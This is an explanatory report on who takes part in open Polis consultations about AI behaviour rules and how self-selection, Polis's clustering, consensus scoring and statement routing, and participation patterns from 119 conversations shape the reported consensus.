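# Who takes part in open Polis consultations on AI behaviour rules, and how that shapes the consensus

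## What an open consultation on AI rules is, and what self-selection means

Polis is an open-source online tool for collecting opinions from large groups. Participants vote on short statements and can add their own. The software then sorts participants into opinion groups and identifies the statements every group supports. Its developers began work in 2012, and conveners have since used it in thousands of conversations tied to policy making, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). Since 2023, some of these conversations have been about how AI systems should behave. Sometimes anyone with the link could take part, and sometimes a survey company supplied the participants.

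An open consultation collects votes only from people who found it and chose to join. This self-selection is a problem because those people may differ from everyone else in the very opinions being studied.

### What participants and conveners do

Someone who opens a Polis link sees a card with one statement, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and buttons to agree, disagree or pass. A counter shows how many statements remain. After each vote, the software selects the next statement. Participants cannot reply to one another, but they can submit new statements in a box below the card. Each can be up to 140 characters and must make sense by itself. People can leave at any time. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed the voting records of 119 Polis conversations and found that half of all first visits lasted less than four minutes. The invitation can also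 be brief, such as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

The convener, who sets up the conversation, picks the topic, writes the first statements (the seeds), decides whether participants must log in, and chooses whether new statements appear at once or only after approval. Voting usually runs for one to three weeks, according to the *Usage* guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis. Gelauff points out that the convener also effectively decides who hears about the conversation by choosing where to advertise it and when to send reminders. The data files that Polis exports don't record these choices.

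### Why anyone would put AI rules to a vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) argued that the companies that build language models should not be the only ones deciding how those models behave. It cited research in which the values that models express match those of a limited slice of society. The team came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI. Part of the attraction was practical. Developers have long shaped models with ratings from hired workers, which are of little use to outsiders. A written list of principles is much easier for the public to understand and debate, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes.

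Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) wanted to build consensus about what people need from AI and what they fear, so it joined CIP's programme of alignment assemblies, which are public exercises on how to build or govern AI. It hoped to pass the results to technology developers and policymakers. The Taiwanese cabinet was drafting a basic law on AI at the time.

A sentence written by a member of the public can enter a model's training through Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed. The trainers first reword the sentence as an instruction for comparing answers. In Anthropic's exercise, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, the model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. Trainers use many of these judgements to train a scoring model,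 and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot towards responses that score well. The principle therefore influences the chatbot through comparisons made during training, and the finished chatbot does not look it up. The strength of that influence is uncertain. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025), a paper on choosing and testing such principles, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

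### Three ways of finding participants

The cheapest way for a convener to recruit participants is to post an open link and perhaps buy some advertising. The Computational Democracy Project reports that a few hundred dollars of advertising has brought organisations between 500 and 2,000 participants, but warns that this does not ensure a representative sample.

A convener with more money can hire a survey company, which keeps a list of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay. The convener asks for, say, a thousand adults with set shares by age, sex and region, and the company invites people until it has filled each quota, turning away the rest. The convener can also add conditions, as Anthropic's exercise did by screening out people who had no familiarity with generative AI.

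A representative sample from a survey company reduces self-selection bias compared with an open link, but does not remove it. An open link draws people who are interested in the topic. People on a survey company's list also selected themselves, but they did so earlier and probably for reasons that had little to do with AI. Barry's *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, therefore overstates what such a sample can do when it advises conveners to consider procuring a representative sample "to fully avoid self-selection bias". A quota fixes only the shares of the groups it names. It cannot ensure that 45-year-old women who take paid surveys think about chatbots as other 45-year-old women do.

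With random invitation, the convener draws names or addresses by lot from a list that covers the whole population. Unlike with an open link or a survey company's list, invitations are distributed by chance, but people still choose whether to accept. Meng (2018) notes in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* that even when a survey starts from a random draw, researchers get data only from those who chose to respond.

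Self-selection is therefore a series of decisions, and the person at the keyboard does not make all of them.

| Stage | Open link | Vendor-recruited quota sample | Random invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing of the consultation | Convener's publicity, then news and word of mouth | Survey company, from people already on its list | A draw by lot |
| Joining | The person | The person, subject to quotas and screening | The person |
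| Casting enough votes to count | The person | The person | The person |
| Writing statements | The person; the moderator can reject the statement | The person; the moderator can reject the statement | The person; the moderator can reject the statement |
| Returning for later statements | The person | The person | The person |

Open and recruited exercises differ sharply only in how people hear about them and join. After joining, participants in both see much the same screen and have much the same freedom to stop. Polis leaves people who cast fewer than seven votes out of its opinion groups, unless they answered every available statement or the conversation was very small. Only 15.8% of the participants in Gelauff's data submitted a statement. New statements keep arriving after people leave, but Gelauff could trace a second visit for only 8.5% of participants. That figure may be too low,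 because someone who clears their browser cookies looks like a new person.

Payment can somewhat reduce self-selection in voting, because a convener who pays can require a minimum amount of work, but it does not give people ideas for new rules. Anthropic's version of Polis required 30 votes (or all the votes available, if fewer) before anyone could add a statement.

### The arithmetic of who joins

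Suppose a town of 100,000 adults splits evenly over a proposed rule that chatbots should refuse to discuss elections. Supporters care more, so 2% of them join the consultation, compared with 1% of opponents. That makes 1,000 supporters and 500 opponents, so support among participants is 67%.

If the same consultation were held in a country of 10 million with the same joining rates, 100,000 supporters and 50,000 opponents would take part, and measured support would again be 67%. Doubling both rates would not change that percentage either, because only the ratio between them matters. The conventional margin of error would fall from about 2.4 percentage points with 1,500 participants to about 0.24 with 150,000, but the result would still be off by 17 points.

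Meng, a statistician at Harvard, sets out the general rule. Give every person in the population two numbers. X is 1 if the person agrees with the statement and 0 if not; R is 1 if the person joined and 0 if not. The participants' mean of X is the mean of R × X divided by the mean of R. Subtract the population's mean of X, and what remains is:

participants' mean − population mean = covariance of R and X ÷ mean of R

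The covariance is the mean of R × X minus the product of the means of R and X. It is positive when supporters are more likely to join, and zero when joining is unrelated to opinion. In the town, the mean of R × X is 0.01, the mean of R is 0.015 and the mean of X is 0.5. The covariance is therefore 0.01 − 0.0075 = 0.0025, and dividing it by 0.015 gives 0.167, the 17-point gap. Meng stresses that the identity is exact and requires no assumption about how people came to join. Applying it to opinions does, however, require people's recorded answers to be true.

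Meng also writes the same error as a product of three things: the correlation between R and X, the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is the share of the population that joined, and the standard deviation of X. This version shows how little selection is needed to produce the error, since the correlation in the town is only about 0.04. From a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it in the survey. A correlation of that size would make 2.3 million responses no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400 people. By the same measure, the 1,500 volunteers in the town are no more accurate than a random sample of nine. The post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), on a statistics blog at Columbia University, explains that even a small bias is very hard to overcome by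 adding respondents, unless they make up nearly the whole population.

In Polis, each statement has its own error. The same participants could match the population almost perfectly on whether an AI should be respectful and be far off on whether it should protect offensive speech. R can also cover more than who joins. If R is 1 for everyone who voted on a particular statement, the identity accounts for who heard about the consultation, who joined, who stayed and who returned. It doesn't account for who writes statements, because a statement that nobody wrote has no votes that could be biased.

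### Two aims, and what selection does to each

How much this matters depends on the convener's purpose. In *Online Deliberation Design*, a review of research on online forums, Davies and Chandler (2011) distinguish between forums meant to produce decisions, to affect opinions or knowledge, and to generate ideas. They recommend settling the purpose before the details of who takes part.

If a convener wants to estimate what a public thinks, selection bias is an error, and participants' enthusiasm or thoughtful statements do nothing to reduce it. To report that most Americans favour a rule, a convener needs participants whose chance of voting on it is unrelated to their view of it, or a correction that comes close to achieving this. For this reason, Huang and colleagues matched their sample to US adults on several characteristics, but they were still careful not to claim too strongly that their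 participants' input represented the will of the US public as a whole.

A convener may instead be looking for ideas, or for agreements that could work among the people who care about an issue. An unrepresentative group can be good at this, because a useful statement is useful regardless of who else takes part. Huang and colleagues note that the people whom AI harms most are well placed to recognise the harms, but a representative sample will contain few of them. A group that makes up 1% of the population would get about ten places in a sample of 1,000, while an open call through its own associations might bring in hundreds. Barry recounts that vTaiwan's discussion of Uber widened from regulating one company to the existing taxi industry, a gain that did not depend on how many people held each view.

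The people behind Polis mostly describe it in this second way. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) credit it in *Polis* with building shared understanding and points of consensus. Barry recommends it for the early and middle parts of a process, but says that it cannot supply a "stamp of approval" at the end and that a referendum is better for that where one is available.

Self-selection is still a problem here, though a smaller one. An agreement is workable only if the people who could block it, or who must live under it, had some part in it. For AI rules, those people are hard to identify, since one model may serve a great many people who never heard of the consultation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises a related worry, that a collectively written constitution is a kind of majority rule, governed by the principles most participants chose. In an open consultation, the majority of participants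 may not represent the majority of any wider group.

People also confuse the two aims in practice. Gelauff found that facilitators, journalists and researchers routinely report the opinion groups from a Polis conversation as a finding about a public. An open link is a sound way to gather ideas, but a convener may then announce that the public agrees on the result. That announcement is an estimate of public opinion, so the arithmetic of the 67% applies to it.

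## How Polis turns votes into opinion groups and consensus statements

Polis uses only the votes to identify opinion groups and calculate whether every group agreed on a rule for AI. It does not process the wording of the statements, and Small and colleagues note that the same method would work if participants voted on pictures or audio. As votes arrive, Polis repeatedly arranges them in a table, places participants on a map, divides the map into opinion groups and scores each statement. It also works out which statements to show people next.

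### The vote matrix

The table, or vote matrix, has one row per participant and one column per statement. Polis enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most cells stay empty because few people vote on every statement. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median Polis dataset in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, had votes in only 15.5% of its cells. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* says that many participants will not see many statements, but that algorithms can still find patterns in the votes.

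The next calculation cannot handle empty cells, so Polis fills each one with the average vote on that statement. In this invented example, Ana has not voted on the third statement:

| Participant | The AI should admit when it is unsure | The AI should refuse to discuss elections | The AI should protect offensive speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | (empty) |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Chloe | 1 | −1 | 1 |
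| Dev | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The votes on the third statement average 0.33, so Polis fills in Ana's missing vote as 0.33, a mild agreement. But Ben, who voted as she did on the other two statements, disagreed with the third. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) notes that this method may seem crude and that it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them.

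The filled-in values affect only the map and the groups. When Polis later calculates how far a group agrees with a statement, it counts recorded votes, including an automatic agree vote from the statement's author.

### From votes to a map

Polis draws the map using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for summarising many columns of numbers in a few. PCA finds the direction along which participants' votes differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. A participant's positions along these two directions are their coordinates on the map. In the example, the first direction would depend mainly on the statements about elections and offensive speech, because those split the participants. The statement about admitting uncertainty would have little effect, because almost everyone agreed with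 it.

Before running PCA, Polis subtracts each column's average from its entries. Missing votes were filled in with that average, so they become zero, and someone with few votes lands near the centre whatever they think. Polis partly offsets this by multiplying each participant's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the participant voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc". The correction treats a person's first few votes as a guide to their later ones, but Polis tends to show revealing statements first, so it can push people out too far.

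The seven-vote rule deals with the same problem by leaving out people who have voted only a few times, who would otherwise clump around the centre and blur the groups. Small and colleagues chose seven from experience and describe the number as somewhat arbitrary. Votes from people who cast fewer than seven normally don't count towards any group's level of agreement. This can affect many people, since at least a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer on their first visit.

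Grossi also objects that PCA was not designed for binary data such as Polis votes. The votes are not strictly binary, since participants can also pass, but passes are a problem for PCA too. It treats a pass as the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing, although a participant may pass because the statement is unclear or because they don't care about it.

Grossi's other concern is that PCA chooses the map that loses the least information in total, measured by squared distances between participants' full voting records and their places on the map. Even if the total loss is small, the map could badly misrepresent a few people with unusual views. Grossi suggests that a democratic tool should look for a map that also meets some standard of fair representation.

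### From the map to opinion groups

Polis divides the map using k-means clustering, where k is the number of groups. The method places k centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its participants. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. To reduce the data needed to update the display, Polis first sorts participants into 100 small clusters, then runs k-means again to combine these into the opinion groups.

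Polis tries every number of groups from two to five and compares the results by their silhouette coefficient, which is high when participants are close to members of their own group and far from everyone else. The best number can change briefly as votes come in, especially early in a conversation, so Polis adopts a new number only after it has scored best at least four times in a row.

The developers chose k-means for its simplicity. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says that k-means can find fewer kinds of patterns than newer methods but is relatively predictable and easy to interpret. It adds that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups. The groups are meant to make a large conversation understandable by showing participants where they stand, what people elsewhere on the map think and what the groups have in common. Small and colleagues expected that showing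 people this common ground while they were still voting would help move deadlocked issues forward.

### How Polis scores consensus

Once it has groups, Polis can calculate group-aware consensus (GAC), a score from 0 to 1 for each statement. It first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

P(agree | group, statement) = (agree votes in the group + 1) ÷ (all votes in the group + 2)

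It then multiplies these estimates together:

GAC(statement) = P(agree | group 1, statement) × P(agree | group 2, statement) × … for every group

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate. With no votes, the estimate is ½. With three votes, all agreeing, it is 4/5 rather than the raw share of 100%. With hundreds of votes, the smoothing makes almost no difference. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses another name for the same score, adds that the smoothing also prevents division by zero.

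Suppose that a conversation has two groups, and they vote as follows on "The AI should admit when it is unsure":

| Group | Agree | Disagree | Pass | All votes | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 79 | 9 | 10 | 98 | 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 |
| Smaller group | 11 | 3 | 4 | 18 | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 |

The statement's GAC is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. In a simple count of all 116 votes, 78% agree.

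A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement, because both add to the vote count without adding to the agreements. If the four people in the smaller group who passed had disagreed instead, the GAC would still be 0.48. If they had not voted on the statement, the group's estimate would be 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75, and the GAC would rise to 0.60. A low score can therefore mean that people opposed a statement or that they found it unclear.

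The groups also count equally, whatever their size. If ten times as many people in the smaller group had voted in the same proportions, the GAC would be 0.49, almost the same as before. So each person's vote matters more in a small group. Changing one vote from pass to agree raises the GAC by 0.04 in the smaller group and by 0.006 in the larger one.

The developers designed the score this way to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". If 900 people in one group all agree with a statement and 100 people in another all reject it, overall support is 90%, but the GAC is only about 0.01. A statement with 75% support in both groups would score about 0.56. A small group united against a statement can thus keep it off the top of the list, as the Computational Democracy Project intends.

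This protection covers only people who took part, and only minorities that the software places in a group of their own. Grossi warns that k-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. A minority absorbed into a larger group in this way can no longer hold down the score.

A statement's score can also change without anyone changing their vote if the software groups participants differently. In an example from Blair and colleagues, 60 of 100 participants agree with a statement, 30 in each of two groups. If both groups have 50 members, the score without smoothing is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the software instead places 20 of the second group's dissenters in the first group, the groups have 70 and 30 members. Agreement is then 43% in the first group and 100% in the second, and the score rises to 0.43.

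The number of groups also affects the score. A statement with 80% agreement in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups, but 0.33 if there are five. Comparing GAC scores between conversations with different numbers of groups is therefore misleading. Polis can rank statements by GAC, but the formula sets no threshold for consensus, so someone has to choose one.

### Statements that typify a group

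Polis uses a separate score, representativeness, to find the statements that set a group apart. For a group g, a statement c and a type of vote v (agree or disagree), the score is:

R(v, g, c) = P(v | g, c) ÷ P(v | everyone outside g, c)

Polis estimates both probabilities with the same smoothing as before. The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* specifies that the total includes everyone who voted on the statement, so passes count here too.

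In the example above, the estimated chance of disagreeing is (3 + 1) ÷ 20 = 0.20 in the smaller group and (9 + 1) ÷ 100 = 0.10 outside it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the smaller group a representativeness score of 2 for disagreement, which means its members were twice as likely to disagree as other participants. A statement can therefore distinguish a group even when most of its members agree with it, as they did here.

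A high ratio may rest on very few votes, so Polis multiplies it by a statistic that reflects how confident one can be that the two groups really differ. To describe a group, Polis first looks for statements that its members are unusually likely to agree with, and uses disagreements only if it finds none.

### How Polis chooses the next statement

Routing, the rule for choosing which statement a participant sees next, affects how many votes each statement receives. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, it is meant to show statements that help place people on the map, show statements likely to foster consensus, and give new statements a chance. Polis uses a lottery weighted by priority. A statement's chance of appearing next is its priority divided by the total priority of all statements still open to that participant.

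Gelauff sets out the formula from the source code:

p = (P + 1) ÷ (S + 2)

a = (A + 1) ÷ (S + 2)

importance = (1 − p) × (E + 1) × a

priority = [importance × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the number of agree votes on the statement and P is the number of passes.
- S is the total number of votes on it, including disagreements.
- a and p are the smoothed shares of agree votes and passes.
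- E is the statement's extremity, its distance from the centre of the map. A high value means that votes on the statement help to separate the groups.

Small and colleagues define a statement's extremity using an imaginary participant who agreed with it and voted on nothing else. Blair and colleagues found that the source code instead uses an imaginary participant who disagreed. The discrepancy may have arisen because the code is easy to misread, since Polis's database stores an agreement as −1 while the exported files store it as 1.

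The term 1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5) is a bonus for new statements. It is 9 for a statement with no votes, 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen, and then approaches 1. Squaring makes these differences larger, but Gelauff calculates that a new statement is still only about ten times as likely to appear as an evenly divided one of equal extremity with twenty votes.

Statements that draw agreement are much more likely to appear than statements that draw disagreement. Suppose two statements have the same extremity and ten votes each, with everyone agreeing with the first and disagreeing with the second. Their values of a are 11/12 and 1/12. Neither has any passes, so p is 1/12 for both, and the bonus for new statements is also the same. The importance of the first is therefore 11 times that of the second, and squaring makes its priority 121 times as high. After thirty votes each, the values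 of a are 31/32 and 1/32, and the priority ratio is 31², or 961 to 1.

The same calculation gives the chances for other results after ten votes, relative to a statement that everyone rejected:

| First ten votes | a | p | Relative chance of appearing next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agree | 11/12 | 1/12 | 121 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 6/12 | 1/12 | 36 |
| 5 agree, 5 pass | 6/12 | 6/12 | about 11 |
| 10 disagree | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
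| 10 pass | 1/12 | 11/12 | 1/121 |

Passes especially reduce a statement's chance of being shown because they lower both a and 1 − p. Gelauff warns that a few early passes can keep a statement hidden from participants for a long time.

The table shows that an evenly split statement starts at a disadvantage to a unanimously supported one. After ten votes, its E + 1 must be 1.83 times as high for it to have the same chance of being shown. This also complicates the explanation in The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* that participants are more likely to see divisive statements.

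Polis has not always used these weights. According to Gelauff, every statement had the same priority until January 2018. A bug made the priorities equal again from March 2025 to July 2026. vTaiwan's 2015 ride-hailing consultation took place before the weights were introduced. Consultations on AI rules held in 2023 and 2024 used the weights if they ran the standard software.

Small and colleagues describe routing as "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic". The formula's bonus for new statements fades at the same rate however many statements a conversation has, but they say the rate should probably scale with that number.

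### How early arrivals can shape what later arrivals see

People who arrive early vote before most statements exist, and they miss later ones unless they return. Small and colleagues acknowledge this and add that early statements collect a disproportionate share of the votes. The routing formula suggests that early arrival has a further effect, though Gelauff did not measure it.

Suppose that news of an open consultation spreads first among software developers, and that the first ten to vote on a proposed rule all reject it. Parents arrive later, and most of them would support the rule. The conversation also has 100 other statements, each with ten votes, all of them "agree", and the same extremity as the rule. A parent who votes on 30 statements would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing the rule, compared with about 30% if all statements had equal priority. The rule's GAC would then rest mostly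 on the developers' votes, because few parents would have had the chance to vote on it.

This example is deliberately extreme, and two features of Polis soften the effect. A statement's priority never falls to zero, and the neglected rule keeps more of its bonus than the other statements do as they collect votes. Once each of the others has 50 votes, all in agreement, their advantage falls from 121:1 to about 18:1, and the parent's chance of seeing the rule rises to about 2%.

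The effect of statement order also depends on how many statements there are. Gelauff found that the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in conversations with few approved statements, so the order hardly matters there. The median was only 15% in open-ended conversations, where the order could matter a great deal.

The 2025–2026 bug could provide a test. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from that period with those that used weighted routing, if researchers can establish which conversations the bug affected.

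### How dependable the groups are

Among the 114 conversations for which Gelauff could find the number of groups, Polis reported two groups in 85 (74.6%), three in 20, four in six and five in three. Many public disputes may have two sides, but the software's limits also affect these numbers. Polis cannot choose a single group because its search starts at two, and the silhouette coefficient could not select one anyway, since it needs at least two groups to compare.

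Polis will therefore divide participants even if they all hold similar views. This is a particular risk in an open consultation. If the invitation reaches only AI enthusiasts, Polis might split them by how much they dislike content filters, then report that both groups support some other rule. A reader could mistake this for agreement across a wide social divide, even though all the participants were AI enthusiasts.

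The number of groups can also depend on the history of the conversation, because Polis starts each calculation from the results of the previous one to save time. Gelauff took the final votes from 112 conversations and recalculated the number of groups without this starting point, leaving Polis's other settings unchanged. The new number matched the reported one in only 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine.

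The new numbers show that the same final votes can produce different groups, depending on the intermediate steps of the calculation, though Gelauff does not claim that these numbers are more accurate. The random starting point explains little of the difference, because repeated runs from different starting points gave identical results in 97.8% of cases. Gelauff also could not meaningfully reconstruct the reported groups from the exported data, which do not include the intermediate steps. An outsider can therefore count how each reported group voted but can't check how Polis formed the groups.

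Blair and colleagues tested how missing votes affect the consensus ranking. They used ballots from experiments during the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which more than 2,500 voters each time had marked every candidate they approved of. Because these ballots were complete, the researchers could calculate a full GAC ranking, then hide some votes and see how much it changed. When they hid votes at random, the ranking became noticeably less accurate once fewer than half remained. When they imitated Polis's weighted routing and kept only a small share of the votes, the new ranking tended to run in the opposite direction to the original. The typical Polis dataset has 15.5% of its cells filled, which is in the range where GAC performed poorly.

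François Bayrou, a centrist, had the highest approval of any candidate in 2007, at 47%, but even with complete votes, GAC ranked him 11th out of 12. Blair and colleagues attribute this low ranking to the particular way the software had divided the voters.

This evidence is limited because Blair and colleagues used ballots with 12 or 16 candidates, rather than conversations with a hundred statements, and calculated the groups once at the end, while Polis updates them continuously. They also compared GAC with scores they had designed themselves, which performed better in the same tests. Their results still give conveners reason to be cautious about small differences in GAC, particularly when most participants have voted on only a small share of the statements.

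## Who stays, votes and writes: evidence from 119 Polis conversations

Polis bases its results only on votes, so the outcome depends on how long people stay and who writes the statements they vote on. Gelauff's preprint, released in August 2026, measures both across 119 conversations, which cover many subjects besides AI.

### Where the 119 conversations came from

Gelauff gathered data files exported from Polis, finding some through government registers of algorithms and others through links to Polis reports. After removing duplicates and cleaning the files, Gelauff had 271 datasets and kept 119 for the main analysis, each covering a single event with a clear timeline and at least 100 voters. In these 119 datasets, 113,628 participants cast 6.5 million votes on about 43,500 statements, although someone who joined two conversations counts twice.

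The files record the time of every vote and the final moderation status of every statement, but not when a moderator approved or rejected it. Gelauff had to estimate that time. Polis usually shows new statements quickly, so the first vote from someone other than the author roughly marks when a statement became available.

The 119 conversations are not a random sample of the thousands held on Polis. Gelauff could include only conversations whose data researchers could find, which favours conveners who publish their results. The minimum of 100 voters also excludes poorly attended consultations. One Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of the 119, while Taiwan is not among the ten most common locations. Gelauff advises readers to pay more attention to the range of behaviour than to the exact percentages.

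Some figures in the preprint are also inconsistent. The median conversation has 332 participants in a table but 118 in the text. The lower figure may describe all 271 datasets, which include many small conversations, though Gelauff doesn't say so. The preprint also reports that the smallest of the 119 conversations had 45 voters, despite the minimum of 100.

### How much people vote

Gelauff treats votes less than an hour apart as one visit. This is how much people did on their first visit, from the least active to the most active:

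| Percentile of participants | Votes | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 | 0 |
| 25th | 6 | 49 seconds |
| 50th | 28 | 4 minutes |
| 75th | 63 | 11 minutes |
| 90th | 136 | 24 minutes |

The largest conversation supplied almost 30% of the people in this table, so it could have distorted the figures. It doesn't seem to have distorted those for the typical visit, because the median across conversations is 30 votes and again four minutes.

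At least a quarter of first visits, about 28,000, ended before the visitor had cast the seven votes normally needed to be placed in an opinion group. Some of these people may have returned and cast the remaining votes. Others may have qualified by voting on every statement available at the time, but that would have been difficult with at most six votes, since three-quarters of the conversations opened with at least 16 seed statements.

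Returning visitors can't account for most of the shortfall either. Gelauff reports a return rate of 8.5%, but also a count of 12,380 returning participants, which would be about 11%. Even if all 12,380 had cast too few votes on their first visit and made up the difference later, about 14% of participants would still have fallen short, apart from the few who had answered everything.

This estimate is also weaker because it relies on browser cookies to identify participants. Someone who votes five times on a phone and thirty times on a laptop is counted as two participants, one of whom appears to have quit early. Two people who share a computer can be counted as one. Gelauff can't tell how often either happens, so the true dropout rate may be lower than the rate calculated from the files.

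Votes are also very unevenly spread among participants. The percentiles and the overall total imply that the most active quarter cast at least 40% of all votes, while first visits by the least active quarter produced less than 3%. People who vote on a hundred statements therefore affect far more results than people who stop after ten. If the two groups think differently about AI, the results will lean towards the views of those who vote more, even when the participants as a whole resemble the public.

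In a larger set of 155 conversations, Gelauff found that votes against the majority took 10.1% longer than votes with it, after adjusting for the length and controversy of the statements. Someone with unusual views would therefore get through slightly fewer statements in four minutes. Gelauff did not test whether such people also leave sooner.

### Short lists, long lists and late statements

Gelauff compared each participant's votes with the number of statements they could have voted on. In some conversations, most people answered nearly everything. In others, they answered a small fraction. Gelauff calls the first kind exhaustible and the second open-ended:

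| | Exhaustible | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 48 | 64 |
| Median participants per conversation | 203 | 473 |
| Median statements per conversation | 85 | 208 |
| Median votes on a first visit | 33 | 27 |
| Median length of a first visit | 226 seconds | 226 seconds |
| Median share of available statements answered | 93% | 15% |
| Participants who returned | 8.4% | 8.3% |

An exhaustible conversation usually has a fixed set of seed statements and few approved additions. A conversation can also become exhaustible by accident, when most people vote before the convener has approved any new statements. An open-ended conversation keeps growing as participants write statements.

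The gap between 93% and 15% partly reflects Gelauff's method, which sorted the conversations into two kinds by the share of statements people answered. It is more revealing that people spent just under four minutes on a consultation whether its list of statements was short or long.

They did cast six more votes when the list was short. Gelauff suggests that people may keep voting when they can see the end of the list, but conveners did not assign participants to long and short lists at random, so the two kinds of conversation may have attracted different people. Across all the conversations, however, 10% more statements went with about 2% more votes per participant. Gelauff does not reconcile the two results, but under either one, a longer list means fewer votes for each statement. If the 2% figure held as a list doubled in length, each participant would cast only about 14% more votes, and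 the average statement would receive about 43% fewer.

This matters most for statements submitted late. Suppose a conversation has the median size and length in Gelauff's data, with 332 participants arriving at an even rate over 11 days, and the convener approves a new statement at the end of the eighth day. About 90 people have yet to arrive, and about 20 of the earlier participants will come back.

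About 84 newcomers will vote on the late statement if they answer 93% of the list, but only about 14 will if they answer 15%. If those 14 votes are split equally between two opinion groups, each group has seven, and changing one vote from disagree to agree would raise a group's estimated agreement by 11 percentage points. Polis's bonus for new statements should bring in more votes than this, but not from people who have left for good. A rule for AI systems proposed in the final days may therefore have majority support among all participants even though most of them never saw it.

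### Who sets the agenda

Conveners wrote a median of 23 seed statements before voting began, and half of the conversations opened with between 16 and 32. These seeds made up 17.6% of the final list of statements in the median conversation, but as much as 77% in one. In 61% of conversations, conveners later added more statements, typically nine.

The 15.8% of participants who wrote statements produced more popular ones than the conveners' opening seeds:

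| Author and timing | Statements with majority agreement |
|---|---|
| Convener, before voting began | 70.1% |
| Convener, during voting | 81.6% |
| Participants | 84.2% |

Disagreements made up 29.4% of the votes on opening seed statements and 17.0% of the votes on participants' statements. Both figures cover statements that received at least seven votes from people other than the author.

One possible reason is that conveners include divisive seed statements to bring out differences between participants. Participants may also write what they expect others to support, particularly after seeing a run of popular statements. In *Polis & the Political Process*, Smith, O'Brien and colleagues (2020) report on a British consultation about political campaigning and argue that people naturally word their statements to attract agreement, and that people are generally more willing to agree with a statement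 than to disagree with its opposite.

The comparison is also uneven because participants' statements had to get past a moderator and then collect seven votes, while conveners had no reason to reject their own seeds. Unpopular statements by participants were therefore more likely to drop out before Gelauff could count them. Some statements that conveners added during voting also closely resembled earlier ones from participants. A convener can't edit a statement, so correcting a typo means rejecting the original and posting a new version, which then appears in the files as the convener's own.

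The British consultation shows how much wording can matter. Demos, the think tank that ran it, wrote two seed statements in favour of looser rules. 56% of voters agreed that "less red tape" would let politicians say and do what their voters wanted, but only 32% agreed that less regulation would make data-driven campaigning more efficient. A convener who had written only the first statement would have formed a very different impression of public opinion from one who had written only the second.

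Seed statements can also supply much of the consensus. Smith and colleagues reported overwhelming support for more openness about campaign methods and funding, but Demos had written three of the four statements behind that finding, and participants added little on the subject. Nobody proposed regulating the people who commission data-driven campaigns, rather than the companies that supply them, so the consultation produced no result on that question.

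Authors never vote on their own statements, because Polis assumes they agree and records their agreement automatically. To test this assumption, Gelauff predicted each author's vote from their votes on earlier statements and from how votes on those statements correlated with votes on the new one. If people who shared the author's earlier opinions mostly rejected the new statement, the method predicted that the author would reject it too.

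There was enough information to do this for 6,980 of 14,105 statements. For 18.5% of those, the method predicted that the author disagreed with the statement. People might write a statement they oppose to see how others react, or to have the other side's view considered. But the prediction is based on voting patterns, so it may be wrong for some authors who hold an unusual combination of views. One automatic vote makes little difference among hundreds, but it could matter for a statement submitted late that has seven votes in a group.

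### What moderators let through

Of the 115 conversations whose moderation setting is known, 59 used strict moderation, which hides new statements until a moderator approves them. In the rest, moderators could only remove statements after they had appeared. Polis doesn't notify authors about what happens to their statements.

Moderators rejected about 45% of the 37,366 statements that participants submitted in the two kinds of conversation, and made no decision on another 17%. People other than the author voted on fewer than half of all submissions. These totals depend heavily on a few large conversations. The median rejection rate was 14.0% in exhaustible conversations and 30.1% in open-ended ones. Almost 90% of submissions reached another participant in the median conversation of either kind.

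*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) offers a partial check on Gelauff's overall figure. It used four Polis exports, one from vTaiwan and three from Klimarat, Austria's citizens' assembly on climate. Keeping only the statements marked for inclusion removed roughly half of each file. Some of the removed statements were off-topic or inappropriate, and others had received no votes. The share removed is close to Gelauff's figure, but Gelauff's collection includes Austrian conversations, so the two sources may overlap.

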